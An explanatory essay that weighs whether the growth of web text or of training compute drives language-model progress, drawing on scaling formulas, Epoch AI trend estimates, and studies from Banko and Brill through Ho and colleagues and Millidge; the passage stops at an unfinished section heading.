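# Does the growth of online data speed up AI progress, compared with the growth of compute?

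## Online data, compute, and what "faster" would mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. Their developers take most of it from the public web, where people posted it for other reasons. The web is still growing, as is the computing power that AI companies run, and the models have improved quickly over the same years. The question is how much the growth of the web has contributed to that improvement, compared with the growth of computing power. The answer depends on what "online data" and "faster" mean, as each can mean more than one thing.

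### How developers make a language model

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, one token is about 0.8 of a word, or roughly four bytes of plain text, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). A 1,000-word article is therefore about 1,250 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. Nobody enters facts or rules by hand, but a model predicts the next line of a chemistry textbook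 better if its parameters encode some chemistry, so training tends to produce parameters that do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

A base model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with a list of similar questions. To make it easier to use, developers train it further on material they have chosen, such as worked solutions or tasks whose results a program can check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this later training with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

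Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its whole recipe, gives a rough idea of how training text is divided between stages. For the version with seven billion parameters, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in a middle stage and 45 billion in the final one, so the two later stages make up about 3 per cent of the total. The later text is also selected much more strictly, so token counts are a poor guide to how much each stage matters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a middle-stage mix of 100 billion tokens that the developers sampled from a pool of 2.19 trillion to improve particular capabilities.

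### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating point operations. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) added these up to six operations per parameter for every training token, which gives the rule that the field has used since:

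C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For pretraining the small Olmo 3 model, the rule gives 6 × 7 billion × 5.93 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of around 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, about 200 times as much. The rule is approximate. It leaves out the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) stresses that it matters a good deal which parameters are counted in N.

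Data and compute are hard to compare using this formula because D is a factor in C. A laboratory that doubles its text and keeps its model the same size doubles the compute it needs. If its compute is fixed, it has to halve the model. Text and compute are therefore not separate inputs whose effects can be added up, and it makes little sense to ask which "contributed more". We can still ask whether text or model size has been growing, and what further growth would require.

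### What is online, what people add, and what laboratories use

The stock of text is what exists online at a given time, and the flow is what people add in a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web, meaning the pages a search engine can find, held 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimate that it grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, for example, the net flow would be about 25 trillion tokens a year. If everyone stopped writing, the flow would drop to zero, but a laboratory could still use the existing stock.

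The same authors estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens across the whole internet in 2024. This much larger figure includes closed platforms that search engines mostly do not reach, so it overstates what a laboratory could collect.

A third quantity, the amount of text a laboratory trains on, is far smaller. When Villalobos and colleagues made their estimates, the largest training sets typically held about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion, about 3 per cent of the indexed web's 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues believe that 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after duplicates are removed, is good enough to train on without much harm to the result. Even if the 510 trillion tokens contained no duplicates, that would leave roughly 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens, and Llama 3's training set would be roughly 7 to 30 per cent of that.

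So training sets can grow without the web growing, and vice versa. The same authors estimate that the training sets of notable language models grew about 2.4-fold a year up to 2024. The web grew much more slowly, so developers must have found most of their extra text by using more of what was already there.

People who argue that online data is important often start from the claim that without the internet there would be no ChatGPT. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the stock of data already online, and it doesn't show whether the 25 trillion tokens added next year will make any difference to next year's models.

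### Measuring capability

To say that models improve faster, one needs something to measure them with, and the available yardsticks disagree about when the improvement happened.

Loss is the oldest of them. It measures a model's error in predicting text. One takes a sample that the model has not trained on, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

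loss = average of −log(p)

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models, all on a fixed sample of the company's own code. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, GPT-4 40 per cent, and the recent models more than 45 per cent.

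According to OpenAI's account in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, models began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics with some consistency at a loss of around 0.76, even though that change in loss looks modest. Nobody could have predicted this from the loss alone, and Pachocki grants that it was not clear beforehand which skills would appear at which loss. This is partly because loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are easy to guess, and the few that the proof depends on hardly affect the average.

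Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, as Kaplan points out, and at OpenAI those gains were large. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Hardly anyone would call AI progress slow in those years, which included the first "reasoning models" (models that work through a problem in steps before they answer). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came mostly from later training.

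Comparing loss between companies is harder still. If a tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one contains more text to predict, so the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring loss in bits per byte of text. That does not help when two companies test their models on different samples, and the choice of sample matters a lot because predicting code is different from predicting casual writing.

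Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, come closer to what people mean by capability. But the research institute Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores are too close to tell them apart. No single benchmark covers the period from GPT-4 to the present.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to stitch many tests together. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability C will score, on a benchmark with difficulty D,

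expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C and D stand for capability and difficulty, not compute and data. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent, and the slope α determines how sharply the score climbs around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The model has improved by the same amount in both cases, so a large jump on one benchmark is weak evidence of a large jump in general.

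Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences between models and changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests. Developers can tune a model to the popular benchmarks that the index draws on, and a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. The index is particularly useful for comparing data with compute because Epoch AI fits it to benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about how much compute a model used or when it came out, so any link between compute and the ECI is an empirical finding.

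### What "faster" could mean

Someone who claims that online data speeds up AI progress may mean only that more data makes models better, which is a claim about the level of capability. Or they may mean that the growth of the data makes models improve by more each year, which is a claim about the rate of progress.

OpenAI's loss figures are an example of a change in the rate of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to them, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The steeper line covers well under a year, so it could still turn out to be a temporary burst. A model can also improve in one step without any lasting change of rate. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of it in three, including the ECI. Reasoning models had brought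 both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Epoch AI puts improvement on the ECI at 14 points a year for the best models since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Suppose, as a simplification, that laboratories use all the usable text there is and that every doubling of it adds ten points of capability. A web that grows by 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years, so it adds about 0.7 points each year. Progress is then faster than it would be if the web had stopped growing, but it is not speeding up. For that, the web would have to grow by a rising percentage, or each doubling would have to add more capability than the last. If laboratories are still using only a fraction of the usable text, even the 0.7 points are in doubt, because they could have found more text without the web growing.

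"Compared with compute" is ambiguous too. It can mean that data contributes more to the yearly improvement than compute does, but the two are hard to separate because the amount of training data is a factor in training compute. A clearer question is whether better or more plentiful data produces a more capable model with the same compute. Choosing better text can do this. Training on the 100 billion selected tokens in Olmo 3's middle stage took less than 2 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, so if those tokens improve the model noticeably, they do so with little extra compute. But that gain comes from selection, and developers could get it even if the web had not grown.

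Three views are common. The first is that AI progress came from the internet, because people wrote down an immense amount of what they know and models learned it. People who hold this view say that online text raised the level of AI capability, and often that it mattered more than compute. They are mostly thinking of the total amount of text rather than its growth, so they need a further argument to draw conclusions about the rate of progress.

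Others think that the growth of compute determines how fast AI improves. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and it calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale", where scale includes data. People who hold this view agree that more text makes a model better, but they deny that the web's growth determines how much models improve in a year. Villalobos and colleagues, for instance, hold that growing computing power drove the demand for larger training sets, which would mean that training sets grew because compute did.

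The third view is that progress now depends on data that developers make on purpose. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described training against automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage of 2025. Someone has to build the tasks for such training. Epoch AI, explaining why OpenAI spent less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, notes that good data for the later stages "takes time to design and collect". People who take this view agree that data can raise the yearly rate, and they expect the right data to yield more capability from the same compute, but they don't expect that data to come from the growth of the web.

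## The view that the growth of the internet made the progress

The idea that online data drives AI progress is older than chatbots. Since about 2000, several fields of AI research have advanced when researchers replaced a small, carefully prepared dataset with a far larger one that the web had made easy to collect. People who hold this view see language models as the largest case of this pattern.

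### From a million words to the web

An influential early paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001), studied programs that choose between words people mix up, such as "to", "two" and "too". The program is given a sentence with the word missing and uses the surrounding words to pick the right one. The training data doesn't need to be labeled by hand, because in well-edited text the word the author wrote is the correct answer.

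Most researchers at the time trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained several simple learning methods on up to a billion, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. None of the methods was close to levelling off at the corpus sizes the field normally used. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better spending less on algorithms and more on collecting text.

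Banko and Brill also noted that the text readily available online had reached hundreds of billions of words. A researcher with a million words was therefore using less than a thousandth of one per cent of it. Researchers could get the improvement that Banko and Brill measured without waiting for the web to grow, though it was growing quickly in 2001.

A reply from 2002, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, studied the even simpler problem of estimating how often single words occur. Over a billion words of text, many of the estimates settled on a stable value, but some never did. A likely reason is that some words come in bursts. A politician's name, for example, may appear fifty times in one article and then not at all for months. The estimate then depends on which articles the corpus happens to contain, and a method that ignores topic will keep making this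 mistake however much text it is given.

The best-known statement of the case for data is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira. They noted that even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, and doubted that anyone would reduce language to neat formulas. They preferred to let programs learn from what people had already written. Google had by then compiled a trillion-word corpus from unfiltered web pages, including their spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The Brown Corpus, a standard resource since the 1960s, had a million words with grammatical labels corrected by hand. Halevy and colleagues thought Google's corpus was more useful, despite its errors, because it was much larger and captured many rare cases.

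*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* also explains why data had helped some problems more than others. Speech recognition and machine translation had done well because people transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, so a large training set already existed. Hardly anyone labels the parts of speech in a sentence unless a researcher pays them to. The article therefore recommends methods that learn from unlabelled data, which is much more plentiful. This is close to a description of pretraining, which came about a decade later. But the article adds that the trillion-word corpus could serve as a complete model for certain tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model ...".

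Computer vision also relied on data from the web. In 2009, researchers at Princeton presented ImageNet, a database of millions of photographs they had found through web search engines. The photographs were not reliably labeled, so the researchers paid online workers to check what each one showed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on part of ImageNet, beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* credits the database with driving 15 years of progress in computer vision. On its account, the ideas behind AI's four major breakthroughs were all fairly old, and each breakthrough let models learn from a new source of data. AlexNet let them learn from ImageNet, and the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, let them learn from the text of the internet.

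ImageNet is good evidence that a large web dataset can transform a field, but it does little to show that the dataset has to keep growing. The contest used much the same training images each year while error rates kept falling, so most of that progress came from better use of those images.

For language models, the move to web text was well under way by 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. Its training set came from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, which in effect filtered the pages for quality. These pages yielded 40 gigabytes of text, or about 10 billion tokens. A year later, GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, between 2020 and 2023 developers mainly scaled up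 models trained on increasing amounts of internet text. In 2022 the pseudonymous commentator roon wrote that researchers who used to obsess over clean datasets had begun to feed their models "barely filtered, mostly unedited scrapes of the internet". That description is now out of date, as the strict selection in Olmo 3's later stages shows, but the raw material still comes largely from the web.

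### Lu's argument

The AI researcher Kevin Lu stated this view most boldly in a July 2025 essay, *The Only Important Technology Is The Internet*. Lu argues that the internet was the technology that mattered, and that other architectures could have taken the place of the transformer, though people often trace modern AI to the 2017 paper that introduced it. He bases his argument on several properties of online data.

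The most obvious argument for this view is that the internet provides a large amount of diverse text. Pretraining can use almost any text because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, so nobody has to write or label examples specially. Diversity matters because a model trained only on encyclopedias would get few examples of arguments, jokes or failed repairs.

Lu also thinks that the internet has a natural order of difficulty. If a training set contained only nursery rhymes and research papers in algebraic geometry, a model that had mastered the rhymes would learn very little from the papers. The web also has everything in between, including homework questions, lecture notes and long threads of explanation. Developers don't need to put these in order, because at any point in training some of the text will be only slightly too hard for the model, and the model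 probably improves most from that text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) supports Lu here by listing data with an almost continuous range of difficulty as one of the conditions for scaling.

The web also contains training data for skills people care about. People write online about the things they want to do, such as fixing code or understanding a diagnosis, so a model that gets better at predicting their text tends to get better at useful things too. A computer can generate endless random mazes, but a model trained on them might become very good only at mazes.

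Finally, people have their own reasons to keep producing the data. They post to win an argument, sell something or help a stranger, and no AI laboratory has to pay them. Halevy and colleagues saw the importance of this in 2009. The abstract of their article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* describes building good models from the noisy data that people generate while doing tasks they would do anyway.

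These properties are good reasons to think that the web was unusually valuable training data. A laboratory with today's processors and no internet could have scanned books and newspapers, but it would have had far less code and everyday conversation, and would have had to pay for most of what it collected.

In a passage that a commenter quotes in the online discussion *Textbooks Are All You Need*, the essayist Gwern argues that almost all training data is useless. He thinks web text worked so well because researchers took everything, and so got the useful part too. They did not know how to pick out that part by hand, and their attempts to do so threw away things that mattered. If he is right, the web's size was valuable partly because developers were bad at choosing data. As they get better at it, they should need less text to get the same result, and the number of new pages per year should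 matter less.

Lu's claim about architecture is only partly convincing. The transformer's central mechanism is attention, which lets a model weigh up earlier words when it predicts the next one. Attention had already been important in machine translation for about three years when the transformer appeared, so researchers would plausibly have arrived at something similar by another route. But the designs that already existed were not as good as the transformer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs did about as well on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, because they made poorer use of what came before.

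*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes a longer list of obstacles. Besides suitable data, researchers needed an architecture that could scale, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) that stayed stable, and the infrastructure to run training across many machines. On this account, the smooth gains from scale appeared only after researchers had kept each of these obstacles from holding training back, so the internet was one of several necessary conditions. It may have been the hardest to replace, since a laboratory can design a new optimiser but cannot write as much text as the internet contains. But that would not show how much a little more online data would help.

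Only the last property Lu describes is about the flow of new text, and it is just a reason to expect that people will keep adding to the web.

### The content overhang

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a version of this argument in 2012, before large language models existed. They listed massive datasets among the things that could accelerate AI development. Citing Halevy and colleagues, they wrote that the greatest leaps in speech recognition and translation had come from such datasets rather than from faster hardware or cleverer hand-written algorithms. They also wrote that cheap computing could help people produce and process enormous datasets, so even in their version of the argument, the growth of data was partly an effect of the growth of compute.

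The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted to know how quickly an AI system might go from human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, gives his model as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance is low, even a modest effort brings rapid progress. Bostrom thought it might be very low for what he called content. People have already written down an enormous amount, and a machine that could read as well as a person could get through all of it quickly. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 90,000 years without a break to read as much text as Llama 3 trained on. This unread material is the "content overhang",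 a supply of knowledge that has built up before any machine can use it.

A member of the reading group replied that this gets the order of events wrong, because a system that can read at superhuman speed would probably have read most of the internet already, while it was learning to read. Reading the web does not seem to require human-level intelligence, so developers would presumably use it as soon as it helped, long before their systems reached that level. According to a comment in the same discussion, the overhangs in content and hardware "both seem likely to have been used up already" and are in any case one-off events.

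Another member tried to defend the idea of an overhang by suggesting that a less capable system might not be able to read at all, so the ability would arrive suddenly, with the whole library still unread. The same member conceded that the sudden arrival would itself need explaining. A separate objection was that fast reading provides only theoretical knowledge, while real skill takes practice and setbacks.

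The sceptics were largely right about timing. Language models started far below human level and learned to read from web text. Developers drew on the overhang of online text in stages, and the gains were spread over years. The text used in a large training run grew 1,500-fold in five years, from about 10 billion tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. But the overhang did exist, and Bostrom was right that using it would make machines much more capable.

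More important for this question, the overhang is a one-time event. The AI researcher Will Depue likewise calls internet data a "one-time subsidy". While it lasts, progress can be very fast even if the web does not grow, because the speed depends on how quickly laboratories work through the existing data. After that, they have only what people add each year.

*Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* (December 2024) extended this reasoning to future progress. It argued that decades of data creation and advances in graphics hardware had let AI advance very quickly for a few years, but that both were now used up and further gains would be slow and hard-won. This prediction is a useful test of the internet view because it was clear, and it turned out to be wrong. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been faster since reasoning models arrived.

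The prediction may have failed because laboratories had more usable text left than the essay assumed, or because they found other ways to improve their models. The rise of reasoning models makes the second explanation very likely. Neither explanation requires a sudden increase in what people were posting online. But the newer methods still rely on the existing stock of text. Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Era of Exploration* argues that this step would struggle to make any progress without large-scale pretraining on text. A model that produces random characters will almost never solve a mathematics problem, so it will rarely receive a reward to learn from.

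### From a large stock to faster progress

Today's language models needed a large stock of online text, or at least would have been much worse without it. But the history suggests that the text was not enough by itself. Banko and Brill estimated that the web held hundreds of billions of words in 2001. GPT-2 trained on roughly 8 billion words and GPT-3 on roughly 240 billion, so in quantity alone, the web of 2001 had far more than enough text for GPT-2 and perhaps enough for GPT-3.

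Nobody could have trained a model like GPT-3 in 2001. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, which estimates six operations per parameter for each training token. The fastest supercomputer of 2001, ASCI White, could perform about 7 trillion operations a second, so the training would have taken about 1,400 years. For most of the next two decades, therefore, the amount of text online did not limit language models.

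The growth of the web probably did improve later models by changing what kind of text was available, even when laboratories used only a small part of it. Wikipedia started in 2001, when neither GitHub, where programmers share code, nor the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow existed. A model trained on the web of that year would have seen much less code and far fewer worked explanations. This is the best argument for considering growth as well as size, and it implies that one good new source can help more than a large increase in ordinary pages.

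To show that further growth speeds up progress, one would also need to show that laboratories are short of suitable text and that the new text contains something the old text lacks. Documentation for a new programming language meets the second condition, though another lasagne recipe probably doesn't.

The additions would also have to be large. If returns followed the pattern Banko and Brill found, each further gain of the same size would take ten times as much text. A web that grows by 5 per cent a year takes about 47 years to become ten times as large, and even at 10 per cent a year it takes 24. Their curves came from simple programs and a narrow task, so the exact relationship may not hold for a modern language model. Still, anyone who cites those curves as evidence for the power of data should also accept that they imply slow progress when data grows slowly.

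An experiment could separate the effect of the web's growth from that of compute. A laboratory could train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on text that was online in 2015 and the other on text from today's web. It would have to remove text written by chatbots from the newer data if it wanted to measure what people had added. It would then compare the models on new problems that do not depend on recent events, because the newer web may contain answers to old test questions. If the second model reasoned or programmed better, the improvement would have come from the later web, since both models used the same compute. If the two performed equally well, the web's growth since 2015 would have updated the models' knowledge without making them more capable.

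## The view that compute sets the pace

A laboratory that buys more computers can train on more of the web even if the web doesn't grow. People who hold the compute view think this is most of what happened after 2020. They think computing power determined how much existing text a model could learn from, and therefore how much models improved each year.

### What the growth of compute consists of

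In its November 2026 dashboard update, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It has doubled about every five months, and the largest training runs now use some 10,000 times as much compute as in 2020. The trend has been fairly steady. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and calculated how much compute the largest model should have used by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of fourfold a year gives 10²⁵ operations, and fivefold gives 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 is estimated to have used 2 × 10²⁵, which is between the two.

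Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time they run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these from 2018 onwards and found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6, slightly less than the 4.2-fold a year growth in total compute over the same period, because some figures are missing for some models.

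Growth in training compute doesn't depend on how much people write online. Laboratories pay for it, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. But Epoch AI expects training runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, and frontier runs are on course to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year. On the compute view, AI progress would then slow, however fast the web was growing.

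### Why training sets grew

A laboratory with five times the compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do both. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By the 6ND rule, five times the compute then calls for about 2.2 times as many of each, since 2.2 is roughly the square root of five. Training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year up to 2024, so the growth of compute is enough to explain their growth. The match is partly luck, because laboratories followed different advice before 2022 and many have since trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Still, the web grows only a few per cent a year, far more slowly than training sets did.

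Common Crawl had also already produced more than enough data to train recent language models, according to Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They took 96 of its snapshots of the web and removed adult sites, pages in other languages and obvious junk, which left 36 trillion tokens of English. Removing duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further filters reduced it to 15 trillion. They attributed the demand for ever-larger datasets to the growth of the models.

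Data probably also influences compute, because a large stock of unused text helped to justify spending on chips. Laboratories buy chips because they expect a larger training run to produce a better model, and they would have had less reason to expect this in 2020 if they had already used most of the web. This argument, too, concerns the size of the stock rather than its growth.

### Dividing the credit

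The view that compute sets the pace requires evidence that compute contributed more to progress than the other things that changed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure these contributions in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published test results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 230 of which had enough information to use. The results are losses on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one mostly from newspaper articles.

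They began with the formula from the Chinchilla work, in which a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The next term is the error that comes from having too small a model, and the last is the error from having too little text. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results. Ho and colleagues then assumed that newer models make better use of what they have, as if they had more of it. They replaced D with an "effective" amount of data that grows with the year of publication Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

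effective D = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Suppose a 2020 model reaches a given loss with one billion tokens, while a 2015 model of the same size would have needed four billion. The formula then treats five years of better methods as equivalent to four times the data, D. It also treats better methods as equivalent to more parameters, N. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the yearly gains in effective parameters and effective data multiply to give the yearly gain in effective compute.

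After trying about 90 versions of the model, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. This comes to a 22,000-fold reduction from 2014 to 2023. The compute that laboratories used grew about a million-fold over the same years. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute therefore accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By that method, compute accounts for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

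The study doesn't compare compute with data, though this result is often taken to mean that compute mattered more. More text counts as compute, because the amount of training text (D) is a factor in compute (C). Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, the Shapley method gives 63 per cent of the credit to more parameters, 30 per cent to more training text and 7 per cent to better use of data. Almost a third of the "compute" contribution is therefore the extra text. Better text counts as an algorithm because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the formula can't separate the effect of a better method from that of a cleaner dataset.

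The estimates are also very noisy. Researchers tested models with different tokenizers and procedures, and there are few results from before 2017. Compute and algorithms improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell which lowered the loss. No pair of models in the data shows a saving near 22,000-fold, so that number is an extrapolation.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the 2024 study's lead authors, criticizes his own earlier work. The 2024 model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls about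 tenfold a year once later training is included, with a range of 2 to 50. That is faster than the 2024 study's estimate of 2.8-fold a year, but the range is too wide to be of much use in dividing up the credit for AI progress.

### Algorithms that need compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

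Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend is extended to 2023 compute budgets, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Balancing parameters and tokens as the Chinchilla work recommends contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. With the smaller improvements included, they account for a factor of 3,360 out of the 22,000, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

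If this is right, the compute view is stronger than the 2024 figures suggest. A laboratory that had the better algorithms but not the chips would then have missed much of the progress that Ho and colleagues credited to the algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered this kind of scale-dependence in an appendix and judged it negligible, but that judgement relied on the same noisy test results.

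The extrapolation is very long, though. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budgets are tens of thousands of times larger than a model of that size needs. Gundlach and colleagues report that raising or lowering the difference between the two trends by a quarter changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. They also trained every model on the same web dataset, so they could not measure any gain from better data. Citing other researchers' work, they suggest that better data contributed at most a factor of three, but they consider that figure highly uncertain. The remaining 6.5-fold gap does not measure the effect of data either, because it could equally come from tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

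### Millidge's objection

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this division is misleading, because a large part of the remainder is better data, and that data should have its own term.

Millidge points out that few algorithmic changes in recent years have had a large effect. The main ones he names, training against checkable rewards and the middle stage of training, both depend heavily on the right datasets. Alibaba's Qwen3, a 2025 model, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was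 trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and question-answering that models had written for training. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century. A child who has practised similar questions for years will score higher than an equally bright child who has never seen one.

Part of the objection also applies to compute. Millidge thinks that a model of GPT-4's size would have been much worse on every benchmark if OpenAI had trained it on GPT-3's dataset, even with that dataset expanded to the right number of tokens. As far as is publicly known, nobody has trained such a model. People see a larger model perform better, so they credit scale.

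Epoch AI's Ho finds much of this persuasive. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look different enough for that. He also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute had not grown much, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. The growth of compute also doesn't easily explain the longer record. It has averaged fivefold a year since 2020, yet the Epoch Capabilities Index has climbed faster since reasoning models arrived.

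The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3's dataset was also larger, and training a model of the same size on more tokens takes more compute. When a model learns from another model's output, its training compute also leaves out the compute used to train that other model. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. If Qwen3 learned from text that larger models had produced, some of the benefit of its better data came from the compute used to train those models. This can't fully explain fast progress, however, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out models trained in this way and still estimated that Meta's Llama models became about five times as efficient each year, with an interval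 of 2 to 10.

Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and argues from experience in the field. But he proposes a good test: use the same compute to train both an old recipe and a new one, each once on old data and once on new data.

### Changing only the dataset

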